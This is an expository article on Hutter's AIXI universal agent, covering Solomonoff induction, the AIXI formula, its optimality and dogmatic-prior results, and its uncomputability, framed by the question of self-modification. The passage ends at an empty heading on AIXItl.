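# AIXI and self-modification: what the theory of a universal agent requires, permits and leaves out

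## Agents, environments, policies and programs

AIXI is a mathematical definition of an ideal learning agent that starts out knowing nothing about its world and always picks the action with the highest expected total reward. Marcus Hutter first defined it in 2000. It combines sequential decision theory, the mathematics of acting well when the relevant probabilities are known, with Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction, a general recipe for setting those probabilities when they are unknown. The field around AIXI is called universal artificial intelligence, and *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, Quarel and Catt, 2024) gives the current textbook account.

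No computer can run AIXI, but theorists use it as a standard for judging agents that computers can run. Many people expect very capable machines to improve themselves by editing their own code. What AIXI implies about such self-modification depends on a distinction that the word "agent" tends to obscure, between an agent's behavior and the program that produces it.

### The loop

At each step t, the agent sends the environment an action aₜ, and the environment returns a percept eₜ, which consists of an observation oₜ and a numerical reward rₜ. Leike's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), gives the example of a robot whose actions move motors and send data over a network. Its observations come from cameras and other sensors, and its reward comes from a human supervisor or from a module that checks whether the robot has reached a goal.

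The history is the full record of actions and percepts so far, a₁e₁a₂e₂…aₜeₜ. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, for every possible history, including those that never occur. An environment is a rule that gives the probability of each next percept for every history and action. Most work on reinforcement learning assumes that the latest observation contains everything the agent needs to choose well. Universal artificial intelligence drops that assumption, so the whole past may matter, and no situation repeats because the history grows with every step.

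Because a policy maps histories to actions, learning takes place within a policy and does not replace it. An agent that plays chess badly for its first thousand games and well afterwards may have followed one policy throughout, a rule that gives poor moves for short histories and good moves for long ones. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) make this point about Q-learning in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*. Q-learning is a standard algorithm that keeps revising its estimates of which action is best in which state, but its mapping from histories to actions stays the same.

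The value of a policy, in a given environment and from a given history onward, is the expected total reward if the agent follows that policy. An endless sum of rewards can be infinite, so theorists either fix a last step or discount, multiplying the reward at each step by a weight that shrinks fast enough for the weights to have a finite sum. With weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, a reward of 1 at every step has a total value of 1. Value must include rewards beyond the next one. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) illustrates this with a chess player who receives a reward only for winning a game. An agent that maximised only the next reward would have nothing to guide it for most of the game.

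### One policy, many programs

A policy is an abstract mapping, while a program is a particular text that a machine can run. A program computes a policy if its output matches the policy for every history. Many programs can compute the same policy.

Suppose an agent observes one bit at a time, and its policy is to send 1 if it has observed an odd number of 1s so far, and 0 otherwise. Program A stores every observation and recounts all the 1s at each step. Program B keeps one bit of memory and flips it whenever it observes a 1. After a million observations, program A has read stored bits about 500 billion times, while program B has processed each bit once. The programs have little code in common, but they give the same action for every history, so they implement the same policy.

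Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, make this distinction between the "agent function" and the "agent program" that implements it, and also account for computation time. Their agent function records what the agent does at every instant, including when it is still computing and does nothing, so a slow program and a fast one generally implement different functions. In their example, a chess program that searches every line of play to the end would find the best move in each position but lose on time under tournament rules. They therefore distinguish computable functions, for which some program eventually gives the right output, from feasible ones, for which some program on a given machine gives it soon enough.

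Hutter's loop has no such clock. He models a deterministic agent and a computable environment as two Turing machines. A Turing machine, Alan Turing's 1936 model of a computer, follows a finite table of instructions for reading and writing symbols on an unlimited tape, one square at a time. Hutter's two machines share a tape for actions and a tape for percepts, and each has a private work tape. The machines take turns. The agent's machine writes an action, then the environment's machine reads it and writes a percept, which the agent's machine reads before it continues. The environment waits for each action, so the time the agent takes to compute it does not affect the history.

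Programs A and B therefore have the same value in every environment of this kind, because value depends only on the policy, the environment and the history. Hutter uses the letter p for both the agent's machine and the function it computes, which is harmless as long as nothing depends on which program computes that function.

The distinction between an agent's program and its policy matters a great deal for self-modification. Replacing program A with program B changes the agent's code but not its policy, while replacing program A with a program that always sends 1 changes both. Everitt and colleagues mention rewrites that save computing time while leaving behaviour essentially the same, and count them among the changes a designer may want to allow. An argument about whether an ideal agent would "change itself" can go wrong if it is unclear whether only the code changes or the policy does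 too.

There are also policies that no program computes. Programs are finite texts, so they can all be put in a numbered list, but there are too many policies to list this way, because a policy chooses between at least two actions for each of infinitely many possible histories. AIXI's policy is one of those without a program.

### Program length as a measure of simplicity

An agent that knows nothing about its environment needs a way to decide which explanations of its experience to take seriously. The usual advice is to prefer simple ones. Algorithmic information theory, the study of how short a program for a given output can be, makes this advice precise by defining simplicity in terms of program length.

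A function is computable if some Turing machine produces the right output for every input in finitely many steps. Some Turing machines are universal: given a suitable program as part of its input, such a machine imitates any other, much as one laptop runs many applications. Fix a universal machine U and write programs in binary. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that makes U print x and halt:

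K(x) = min { ℓ(p) : U(p) = x }

where ℓ(p) is the length of program p. A string of a million 1s has low complexity. Its program has to specify the number one million, which takes fewer than 30 bits, plus a fixed stretch of code for the printing. A million coin flips almost certainly have no program much shorter than the flips themselves, and simple counting shows why. There are fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs that are more than ten bits shorter than n, and 2ⁿ strings of length n, so fewer than one string in a thousand can have a program that short.

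The choice of U matters little for long strings, because adding a translator of fixed length turns a program for one universal machine into a program for another. For short strings, the translator can be longer than the rest of the program, so whether a string counts as simple depends partly on the choice of machine. A more serious drawback is that no algorithm computes K. One can approach K(x) from above by finding shorter and shorter programs for x, but there is no general way to know when the shortest one has been found.

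The measure is named after Andrey Kolmogorov, but Solomonoff had it earlier. According to the obituary *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009*, Kolmogorov came to it from problems about information and randomness, while for Solomonoff it was something of a by-product of his work on inductive reasoning.

### Solomonoff induction

Solomonoff's problem was to predict how a sequence of symbols continues. *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, his 1964 paper, includes a model in which the prior probability of a sequence depends on the lengths of the inputs that make a universal machine produce it. In modern form, the machine reads its program bit by bit and prints as it goes, with no obligation ever to halt. Imagine feeding it fair coin flips. A particular program of length ℓ turns up with probability 2^−ℓ. The probability that the output begins with x is then the sum of 2^−ℓ(p) over every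 program p whose output begins with x:

M(x) = Σ 2^−ℓ(p)

Short programs dominate the sum, and every program that fits the data keeps some weight. The predicted probability of a 0 as the next bit after x is M(x0)/M(x).

A toy case shows the arithmetic. Suppose the data so far are 010101, and suppose that on some very small machine only four programs print anything that begins this way. (A real universal machine has infinitely many, and the lengths here are invented.)

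| Program | Length in bits | Weight | Next bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat 01 for ever | 5 | 16/512 | 0 |
| Print 010101, then stop | 8 | 2/512 | none |
| Print 010101, then 0s for ever | 9 | 1/512 | 0 |
| Print 010101, then 1s for ever | 9 | 1/512 | 1 |

The weights add up to 20/512. Programs that print a 0 next hold 17 of those 20 parts, so the predicted probability of a 0 is 85%. The probability of a 1 is 5%. If a 0 does arrive, two of the four programs drop out, and the share held by "repeat 01", the simpler of the two that remain, rises from 16/20 (80%) to 16/17 (about 94%). This update needs no separate learning rule, because it only removes the programs that don't match the data from the sum.

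Solomonoff later proved that the method works for any source of data whose probabilities some program can compute. Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* states the theorem for sequences of bits. The expected squared difference between the predicted and true probabilities, summed over every step of an endless sequence, is at most about 0.35 times the Kolmogorov complexity of the source, plus a constant. For a source with a 100-bit description, that is roughly 35 plus the constant. Because this total is finite over infinitely many predictions, the errors must shrink towards zero. The proof requires the true source to be among the hypotheses that the method combines. Theorists call such a learning problem realizable, and the condition is harder to meet when the thing to predict includes the predictor.

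AIXI applies the same weighting to programs that read actions and print percepts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The AIXI Architecture* compares the resulting agent to an ideal scientist, who starts by considering every possible environment and discards those that conflict with the observations so far.

### Probabilities that fall short of one

In the toy case the two predictions, 85% and 5%, add up to 90%. The other 10% belongs to the program that printed 010101 and stopped, which fits all the data but outputs no next bit. A real universal machine always has such programs. Some halt, and others run forever without printing anything more.

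In a probability distribution over infinite binary sequences, the probability of beginning with x equals the probability of beginning with x0 plus that of beginning with x1. A semimeasure only requires the first number to be greater than or equal to the sum of the other two. Solomonoff's M is a semimeasure, and so is the mixture of environments in AIXI.

Wyeth and Hutter (2025) explain in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that it is impossible in general to delete the programs that stop, because no algorithm can determine which programs go on producing predictions for ever. Solomonoff normalisation instead rescales the predictions at each step so that they add up to one. In the toy case it turns 85% and 5% into about 94% and 6%. But normalisation loses a useful property of M, which can be approximated from below by running all programs in parallel and adding 2^−ℓ(p)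 to a running total whenever one of them prints x. Wyeth and Hutter see no canonical way to redistribute the lost probability, let alone one that keeps this property.

The gap affects an agent's decisions, though it is only a technicality for a predictor, because the value of an action depends on how one interprets the missing probability. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret it as the agent's chance of dying, after which there are no more percepts or rewards. Wyeth and Hutter give an example that fits this interpretation. One action always gives a reward of 1. Another gives a reward of 2, but each time the agent takes it there is an even chance that the interaction ends before the reward arrives. If successive rewards are weighted by 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, always taking the safe action has a value of 1, and always taking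 the risky one has a value of 2/3.

They argue that one can just as naturally read the gap as ignorance, and they know of no strong argument that it tends to match a real chance of death. The toy table partly supports this. "Print 010101, then stop" might correctly describe a sequence that ends there, or it might be a hypothesis that makes no further predictions, and its weight in the sum is the same either way.

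### An agent that can reach its own code

In the loop, the agent sends only actions to the environment and receives only percepts from it. Such an agent is dualistic, meaning that its model places it outside the environment. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare it to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons and has no reason to think that the game is computing the player. AIXI's actions respond to percepts, but its policy is fixed, so nothing that happens in the environment can overwrite the rule that selects them.

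Leike considers this picture accurate for a program that plays chess or Go. But a robot's computer is part of the world that the robot acts on. Everitt and colleagues imagine a humanoid robot that plugs itself into a terminal to patch its code, and a Mars rover that drives into a rock and damages its own computer. In both cases, an action on the environment changes the machinery that chooses the next action. Hutter's model has no channel for this because its two machines have private work tapes. A robot running program A might come across program B and install it, or accidentally install something worse. Does the theory of an ideal general agent require an agent to rewrite its own code, exclude this, or leave the matter out?

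## How AIXI is defined

Weighting programs by length gives an agent predictions, but the agent also has to choose actions. Hutter's definition adds a plan that looks ahead to the end of the agent's life, and all of it fits on one line. For an agent whose last step is m, the action at step t is

aₜ = arg max_aₜ Σ_eₜ max_aₜ₊₁ Σ_eₜ₊₁ … max_aₘ Σ_eₘ (rₜ + … + rₘ) · Σ_q 2^−ℓ(q)

where the last sum covers every program q such that U(q, a₁…aₘ) = e₁…eₘ. Here U is a universal Turing machine, max_aₜ means the largest value over all choices of aₜ, and "arg max" means the choice that gives this largest value. Apart from notation, this is the iterative form in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*. It is easiest to read from the right.

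### From the inside out

The sum at the far right runs over every program q that prints exactly the percepts e₁ to eₘ when U runs it on the actions a₁ to aₘ. Each such program contributes 2^−ℓ(q). As in Solomonoff induction, programs that got a past percept wrong are excluded. The actions and percepts from step t onwards are hypothetical, and the sum gives a weight to each possible future. These weights do not add up to one, but dividing them all by the same positive number would not change which action is best.

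The programs are deterministic, yet the sum covers environments that involve chance. Suppose c bits of code make U print whatever bits come after them as percepts. Every sequence of n coin flips then has a program of c + n bits. All 2ⁿ sequences get equal weight, and their total weight equals that of a single program of c bits, so AIXI treats "a fair coin" as one simple hypothesis.

The bracket adds up the rewards from step t to step m in a given future. The formula leaves out past rewards because they are the same whatever the agent does now.

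The remaining symbols alternate between a maximum over actions and a sum over percepts, because the agent chooses its actions but can only average over the percepts that might follow. A chess program looks ahead in a similar way, alternating between its own best move and the opponent's best reply. AIXI's formula replaces the opponent's reply with a weighted average. The maximum over aₜ₊₁ is to the right of the sum over eₜ, so the agent may choose a different aₜ₊₁ for each percept it could receive at step t. In effect, the calculation starts at step m, finds the best last action for every possible history, and works backwards.

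The formula defines an action but does not give a way to compute it. With two possible actions and two possible percepts at each step, looking ten steps ahead involves about a million futures, and the weight of each is a sum over infinitely many programs.

The definition also leaves open the sets of actions and percepts, the machine U and the horizon m. In the first paper on AIXI, *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, Hutter considered the horizon the only significant arbitrary choice. If the agent's lifetime is known, m can be its last step, but usually it isn't known. Discounting only replaces m with another arbitrary number, since every discount rate implies some time scale beyond which rewards hardly matter. Hutter thought that the choice of U made only a slight difference, but this turned out to be wrong.

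### The best policy for a mixture

Recent work usually defines AIXI in two stages. The first merges all the environments in AIXI's hypothesis class into a single one, the universal mixture ξ:

ξ(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ) = Σ_ν w(ν) · ν(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ)

Each ν is an environment, and w(ν) is its prior weight, usually 2^−K(ν). The double bar separates percepts from actions, because ν assigns probabilities only to percepts, given the actions.

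Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, let ν range over all "lower semicomputable chronological conditional semimeasures". "Conditional" means that the probabilities are for percepts given the actions, as the double bar indicates. "Chronological" means that a percept never depends on actions the agent has yet to take. A semimeasure, as before, may assign probabilities that sum to less than one. "Lower semicomputable" means some program can approximate the probabilities from below, as with Solomonoff's M, though it may never be clear how close the approximation is.

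This class contains every computable environment and, with the usual weights, ξ itself. The mixture is equivalent to the sum over programs in the one-line formula, though their values may differ.

In the second stage, AIXI is the policy with the highest value in ξ after every history. Write γₜ for the discount weight on the reward at step t, and Γₜ for the sum of all the weights from step t onwards. The best achievable value after a history h is then

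V(h) = max_a Σ_e ξ(e | h, a) · [γₜ r + Γₜ₊₁ V(hae)] / Γₜ

where r is the reward in the percept e, and hae is the history h extended by one more action and percept. Dividing by Γₜ keeps every value between 0 and 1, provided that each reward lies between 0 and 1. If the sets of actions and percepts are also finite, a policy that attains this maximum after every history always exists. There may be several, because two actions can tie, and the definition does not say how to break ties. Wyeth and Hutter have since extended the definition from sums of rewards to any continuous utility function of the history.

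Most of the optimality theorems about AIXI rest on one simple property of the mixture. Let V(π, ν) be the value of policy π in environment ν, measured from the first step. Then

V(π, ξ) = Σ_ν w(ν) · V(π, ν)

A policy's value in the mixture is the weighted sum of its values in the separate environments.

### An example with two actions

Suppose the agent can take action L or action R, and only two environments fit its history. Environment A has a 2-bit program and gives a reward of 0.5 for L and 0 for R. Environment B has a 4-bit program and gives a reward of 0.5 for L and 1 for R. Their weights are 1/4 and 1/16, which become 0.8 and 0.2 when rescaled to add up to one.

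With two steps left, taking L twice earns 1.0 in either environment. If the agent tries R first, it has a 20% chance of receiving 1, after which it takes R again for a total of 2. It has an 80% chance of receiving 0, after which it returns to L for a total of 0.5. The expected total is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.8, so L is the better first action.

With five steps left, trying R first leads to a total reward of 5 in environment B and 2 in environment A, so the expected total is 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.6. Starting with L gives an expected total of 2.5. AIXI now takes R, although the expected reward on that step is only 0.2 for R, compared with 0.5 for L.

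| Steps left | Try R first, then take the better action | Take L throughout |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 2.6 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 5.6 | 5.0 |
| 100 | 59.6 | 50.0 |

The advantage comes from alternating between maximizing and averaging. If the agent had to fix all five actions in advance, every R would add an expected 0.2 and every L would add 0.5, so the best plan would be five Ls. Trying R is worthwhile only because the agent can respond to what it learns. Designers of learning algorithms often add exploration separately, such as through occasional random actions, but according to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), AIXI solves the trade-off between exploring and exploiting implicitly.

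How much AIXI explores depends on program lengths. If the program for B is k bits longer than the program for A, R is worth trying only when more than 2^k steps remain. In the example k is 2, so the threshold is four steps. If k were 20, the agent would try R only if more than a million steps remained.

### What AIXI's optimality amounts to

It follows directly from AIXI's definition that no policy has a higher value in the universal mixture, a property called Bayes-optimality. But no agent, including AIXI, can earn the most in every environment. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* gives an example with two environments. In one, taking action 0 first leads to "heaven", a reward of 1 at every step forever, and taking action 1 first leads to "hell", a reward of 0 forever. In the other, the actions are swapped. An agent must choose its first action before it has any evidence about which environment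 it is in, and either choice leads to hell in one of them.

Even without irreversible mistakes, acting is harder than predicting. Suppose that an agent earns a reward only by entering the right password out of N candidates. It may have to try N − 1 wrong ones first. If describing the password takes 100 bits, the agent may fail around 2¹⁰⁰ times, whereas the total error of Solomonoff's predictor grows only in proportion to the number of bits. Hutter concluded that no useful bound on AIXI's errors could depend on the complexity of the environment alone, and looked for weaker guarantees.

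AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and strictly better in at least one. Hutter proves this in a few lines in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures*. If such a policy existed, the weighted sum of its values would be higher than AIXI's, because every environment has a positive weight. But that weighted sum is the policy's value in ξ, and AIXI's value in ξ is already the highest possible. AIXI also has a stronger property, balanced Pareto optimality. Any policy that gains over AIXI in some environments loses at least as much in others, when each gain and loss is multiplied by the environment's weight.

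A policy is self-optimising for a class of environments if, in every environment in the class, its average reward per step approaches the best achievable average as its lifetime grows. In the same paper, Hutter proves that if any self-optimising policy exists for a class, then the Bayes-optimal policy for a mixture over that class is self-optimising too. The condition holds, for example, for the class of ergodic Markov decision processes, in which the next percept depends only on the current state and action, and the agent can always return to any state it has left, so it can recover from every mistake.

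The class of all computable environments does not meet the condition, because it contains the heaven-and-hell pair. The theorem therefore covers Bayesian agents built for classes that meet the condition, but not AIXI with its full set of hypotheses.

AIXI learns to predict the consequences of its own behaviour. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* proves that for any policy the agent follows, the value it assigns to that policy converges to the true value, provided that the true environment is in its class. The theorem does not cover actions the agent never takes. In the two-action example with k = 20, a lifetime of a thousand steps, and B as the true environment, the agent takes L every time, correctly predicts a reward of 0.5, and never finds out that R would have given twice the reward.

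### Legg-Hutter intelligence

The weighted sum of values can also serve as a score. *Universal Intelligence* (2007), by Shane Legg and Hutter, starts from an informal definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and makes it precise as

Υ(π) = Σ_ν 2^−K(ν) · V(π, ν)

Legg and Hutter defined Υ(π) as a sum over computable environments with bounded total reward. If the sum covers the wider class of environments above, Υ(π) equals V(π, ξ). AIXI is defined to maximize V(π, ξ), so it has the highest possible score. This is the basis for calling AIXI the most intelligent agent possible, but the score would independently support that claim only if there were a separate reason to trust the weights.

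Scores lie strictly between 0 and 1, because the class includes an environment that always gives reward 1 and another that always gives reward 0. No program computes AIXI's policy, but Leike and Hutter show that programs can get arbitrarily close to its score. Such a program only has to store AIXI's actions for the first few steps and can do anything after that. With discount weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, a table covering the first ten steps gets within a thousandth of the top score.

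*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects that the measure depends on the reference machine and that it favours agents that do well in simple environments. Almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet performance in the few at or below 100 bits determines nearly the whole score. Someone who accepts Occam's razor may consider this emphasis on simple environments a feature. The dependence on the reference machine is more damaging, because changing the machine can reverse the ranking of agents.

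### Why AIXI may stop exploring

AIXI cannot avoid all early mistakes, but we can still hope that it eventually acts well. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) defines two versions of this requirement. A policy is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment in the class, the gap between its value and the best possible value shrinks to zero. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the gap shrinks to zero on average over time, which allows infinitely many bad mistakes as long as they become rare enough. Both versions compare the policy with the best that is still possible from its current history, so an irreversible mistake on the first step does not count against the agent forever.

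Hutter conjectured that AIXI is weakly asymptotically optimal in the class of all computable environments. In 2010 Laurent Orseau disproved this, and proved that no Bayesian agent with a fixed prior can be weakly asymptotically optimal in that class. According to Lattimore and Hutter, the key idea of the proof is that AIXI eventually stops exploring.

The two-action example suggests how this can happen. Suppose k is 20 and the agent lives forever but discounts future rewards, so that it effectively looks a thousand steps ahead at every moment. R isn't worth trying today. Taking L yields 0.5 in both environments, so it gives the agent no evidence about which one it is in. Tomorrow the agent faces the same calculation, so it will never try R.

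Lattimore and Hutter extended the negative result beyond Bayesian agents. In one environment, "up" always gives a reward of 1/2 and "down" always gives 0. A strongly asymptotically optimal policy must, after some time T, stop making long runs of "down" there, because each run would reduce its value by a fixed share. A second environment is the same except that a sufficiently long run of "down" after time T makes every later "down" give a reward of 1. The policy never makes such a run, so it receives the same percepts in both environments and never gets the better reward. So with any computable discounting, no deterministic policy is strongly asymptotically optimal for all computable environments. Weakly asymptotically optimal policies exist for some discount functions, including the usual geometric one, but none of them is computable.

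Other agents do better on this criterion. BayesExp, which Tor Lattimore defined in 2013, is weakly asymptotically optimal. It follows AIXI's policy unless it expects to learn enough to justify a phase of pure exploration. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) presents Inq, which is strongly asymptotically optimal for a bounded horizon. The argument about "up" and "down" does not apply to Inq because it explores at random, with a probability that shrinks over time. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim, 2026) proves that an agent which predicts its future total reward directly, without modelling the environment, gets within any chosen margin of optimal in the long run. The proof requires the agent to give some weight to the truth from the start.

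AIXI's failure here may not be a fault. The paper on Inq notes that an agent satisfies the strong criterion if it destroys itself on the first step and receives 0 reward whatever it does afterwards. Leike and Hutter add that BayesExp has to take exploratory actions that it knows are very likely to be harmful or dangerous. In a world with traps, an agent that tries everything will eventually fall into one, so AIXI's caution could be more sensible. However, this defence assumes that AIXI's prior is reasonably accurate about where the traps are.

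### The dogmatic prior

Leike and Hutter show how badly a prior can misplace them. Take any computable policy π, however foolish, any universal mixture ξ, and a small number ε. Define an environment ν that produces percepts with the same probabilities as ξ for as long as the agent follows π, and gives a reward of 0 for ever after the first deviation. Then form a new mixture:

ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ

This mixture is still universal because it includes ξ, which gives some weight to every environment in the class. ν and ξ predict the same percepts while the agent follows π, so experience leaves their weights at 1/(1 + ε) for ν and ε/(1 + ε) for ξ.

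Deviating from π is worth 0 if ν is true and at most 1 if ξ is, so its expected value is at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε. If following π is worth more than ε, then π's next action is the only optimal one. With ε = 0.01, AIXI follows π as long as it expects π to earn more than a hundredth of the maximum. Leike and Hutter call this a dogmatic prior because the threat of hell makes the agent conform to an arbitrary doctrine that it never tests.

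In one example, the agent earns a reward of 1 for each bit it predicts correctly. Let π be a policy that gets every third bit right. With a dogmatic prior for π, AIXI also gets a third of the bits right, and random guessing would beat it.

We can add the same trap to the two-action example with an environment C, which gives a reward of 0.5 for each L until the agent takes R, and no reward after that. If C's program is also 4 bits long, the expected total reward from trying R first is a third of a unit lower than from always taking L, however many steps remain. Without C, five steps were enough to make trying R worthwhile.

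Changing the machine is enough to produce such a prior, and the change is small when measured by program length. For ε = 0.01, the rigged machine can run any program for the original machine with 7 extra bits. Those 7 bits add about 2.4 to the bound on the total squared error of Solomonoff's predictor over an endless sequence. The same change can fix AIXI's behaviour permanently, because an agent sees only the results of the actions it took, whereas a predictor sees the next bit whatever it predicted.

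AIXI's dependence on the choice of universal Turing machine undermines most of its optimality results. For any machine used to compute the Legg-Hutter score, there is another machine for which the resulting AIXI scores close to the lowest possible. Any computable policy, even one that does nothing, scores very close to the maximum on some machine. If the agent has a finite lifetime, every policy is AIXI's policy for some choice of machine.

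Pareto optimality is a less useful criterion, because Leike and Hutter prove that every policy is Pareto optimal. For any two different policies, there is a history after which they choose different actions. An environment can lead up to that point and then give a reward of 1 forever if the agent takes the first policy's action, and 0 forever if it takes any other. This environment is computable, since specifying it takes only one finite history and one action. The first policy does better than the second there, so no policy can be at least as good as another in every environment and better in some.

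Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, dependent on the choice of machine. They agree that the rigged machines should count as unnatural, but nobody has a satisfactory definition of a natural one. In 2010, Markus Müller tried to derive one from how easily universal machines simulate each other, and found that the probability distribution he was looking for does not exist. Requiring short translations to and from some standard machine still leaves the problem of choosing the standard.

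The damage is limited in some settings. An agent that maximizes only the next reward avoids it in prediction tasks, because later punishment cannot deter it. In ergodic Markov decision processes, a Bayesian agent whose effective horizon keeps growing becomes optimal in the long run. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) suggests adding exploration through Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws one environment at random according to its current weights, acts for a while as if it were the true one, and then draws again. Such an agent is no longer AIXI. AIXI itself is only Bayes-optimal with respect to a prior that someone has to choose, so a claim about what AIXI would do needs either a proof that holds for every universal mixture or a stated assumption about the machine.

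### The same maximisation at every later step

Whichever machine is used, the formula contains a separate maximisation for each remaining step, and all of them use the same program weights and the same sum of rewards. When AIXI evaluates aₜ, it assumes that every action from aₜ₊₁ to aₘ will also be the maximising one for the history up to that point. In the two-action example, trying R with five steps left is worth 2.6 only because the agent will return to L if the first reward is 0. For an agent that would continue with R regardless, the same first action would be worth 1.0.

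The assumption is correct for AIXI as defined. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* notes that reaching a history does not change what the Bayes-optimal policy had already planned to do there. This holds only if the agent discounts consistently, so that the relative weight of two future rewards does not change as they come closer. An agent that always looked exactly five steps ahead would not discount consistently, because at step 2 it would start to count the reward at step 6, which it ignored when planning at step 1.

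Percepts change which programs remain in the sum, and therefore which action is best. But the formula has no term for a later step where a damaged or rewritten machine picks the action.

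## Why AIXI cannot be computed, and what its bounded versions do

No machine can carry out this maximisation exactly. AIXI is uncomputable because a computer that adds up the weights of programs can never be sure that it has found all the programs that count. Even without that obstacle, AIXI would be impractically slow, because the number of possible futures it has to consider multiplies with every step it plans ahead.

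### The sum over programs

A computer can approximate the weight of a possible future from below, as it can Solomonoff's M, by running all programs in parallel and adding up the weights of those that print the right percepts. At any moment, though, some programs have not yet printed anything, and the computer cannot always tell whether they ever will. Turing proved in 1936 that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to decide, for every program and input, whether the run will end.

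A program that hasn't printed anything yet matters most if it is short. Suppose that after a billion steps, the programs found so far make action L look better than R, but a 5-bit program is still running. Its weight of 1/32 may be larger than the combined weight of all the others. R is the better action if this program eventually prints the agent's history followed by a high reward for R, but L is better if it never prints anything.

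### The number of futures

Planning takes a lot of computation even when the agent knows its environment. The earlier example had a million possible futures over ten steps, and over 100 steps it would have about 10⁶⁰. *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2009) describes this exponential growth in computing time as unacceptable for all but tiny horizons. But the computation is finite, and with enough time a computer could plan to any desired accuracy.

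*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* considers removing only the first obstacle. Hutter limits the mixture to environments whose programs have at most l bits and take at most t steps of computation per cycle, where a cycle is one action and one percept. This makes the mixture a sum that a computer can finish. Choosing each action then takes about 2^l times as much computation as it would for a brute-force planner that already knew the environment. Hutter considers the resulting agent useless in practice. In chess, it would be better than any program that searches every line of play within time t, but such programs play very poorly.

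### A proof for every machine

Changing the universal machine does not make AIXI computable either. Leike and Hutter prove this by contradiction in *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015). Suppose some program computes AIXI's policy. An environment could then run this program alongside the agent and compare their actions, giving a reward of 0 as long as the actions match and a reward of 1 at every step from the first mismatch onwards.

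This environment would be computable, so the universal mixture gives it some positive weight w. AIXI follows its policy and receives 0 at every step. Because AIXI learns to predict the consequences of its behaviour, the value it expects from continuing to follow that policy shrinks towards zero. Deviating is always worth at least w, since the environment has predicted every percept correctly and its weight cannot have fallen. If w = 0.001, deviating becomes the better choice once AIXI expects less than a thousandth of the maximum from continuing. The supposed program therefore fails to pick the best action, so it does not compute AIXI's policy.

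### How far from computable

Logicians rank uncomputable problems by difficulty in the arithmetical hierarchy. Limit computability is the level that matters most here. A function is limit computable if some program can produce an endless series of guesses that converges to the right answer.

The halting problem is limit computable. A computer can run the program, guess "never halts" after each step, and switch to "halts" if the program stops. The guess changes at most once, and the one it settles on is always right. However, someone who has seen a million guesses of "never halts" cannot know whether the next one will be different. Leike and Hutter compare a limit-computable function to an anytime algorithm, which offers a preliminary answer whenever the user stops it. If a problem is not limit computable, an ordinary computer cannot approach the answer even in this way. It would need a halting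 oracle, an imaginary device that determines whether any given program halts.

They argue that any ideal of a perfect agent should be limit computable, because otherwise it cannot guide practical research. AIXI may fall short of this standard for two reasons.

The first difficulty is ties between actions. Suppose actions L and R are both worth exactly 0.5. A computer's estimates of the two values converge to 0.5 but may keep overtaking each other, so its guess about the best action can alternate forever. Either action would do, but it is hard for the computer to find out that they are tied.

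The second reason concerns the infinite horizon, where Hutter's original definition takes the expected reward up to step m and then lets m grow without limit. Since some environments in the mixture may stop producing percepts, this definition only counts rewards in histories that go on forever. Leike and Hutter give an example where one action earns a reward of 1 and then everything ends, while the other earns a tiny reward followed by zeros forever. An agent using the original definition chooses the tiny reward. With the step-by-step definition of value used earlier, V(h), it chooses the 1, because V(h) counts every reward the agent receives. V(h) is also easier to approximate, because when no reward is negative, looking further ahead never lowers the total.

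The following table gives their upper bounds on the difficulty of each version. "Higher" means above limit computable in the hierarchy.

| Agent | Finding the best action | Staying within ε of the best value |
|---|---|---|
| Knows its environment, which never stops | Limit computable | Computable |
| AIXI, finite lifetime | At most one level higher | Limit computable |
| AIXI, infinite horizon, every reward counts | At most one level higher | Limit computable |
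| AIXI, infinite horizon, original definition | At most two levels higher | At most one level higher |

The results in the last column are more encouraging, because an agent that accepts any action within a small margin ε of the best does not have to detect ties. If every reward counts, then for every universal machine and every ε above zero, some limit-computable policy stays within ε of AIXI's value. The margin can also shrink towards zero over time at any computable rate. Under the original definition, however, some universal machines have a fixed margin that no limit-computable policy stays within. According to Wyeth and Hutter, a variant of AIXI built on reflective oracles has an anytime algorithm that makes random choices, which is better than anything shown for exact AIXI.

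A limit-computable policy may still not be computable, and for some machines, allowing small errors doesn't help. Leike and Hutter construct an environment that at some point shows the agent a number n and offers two actions. The first gives a reward of 1/2 from then on. The second gives a reward of 1 if the nth program halts, and otherwise produces no further percepts. AIXI's hypothesis class includes this environment because environments have no time limit for responding, so this one can run the nth program for as long as necessary before giving the reward. On a machine that gives this environment enough weight, the right action is always better by at least 1/8. A policy that stayed within 1/9 of the best value would therefore reveal which programs halt, and no computable policy can do that.

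### AIXItl

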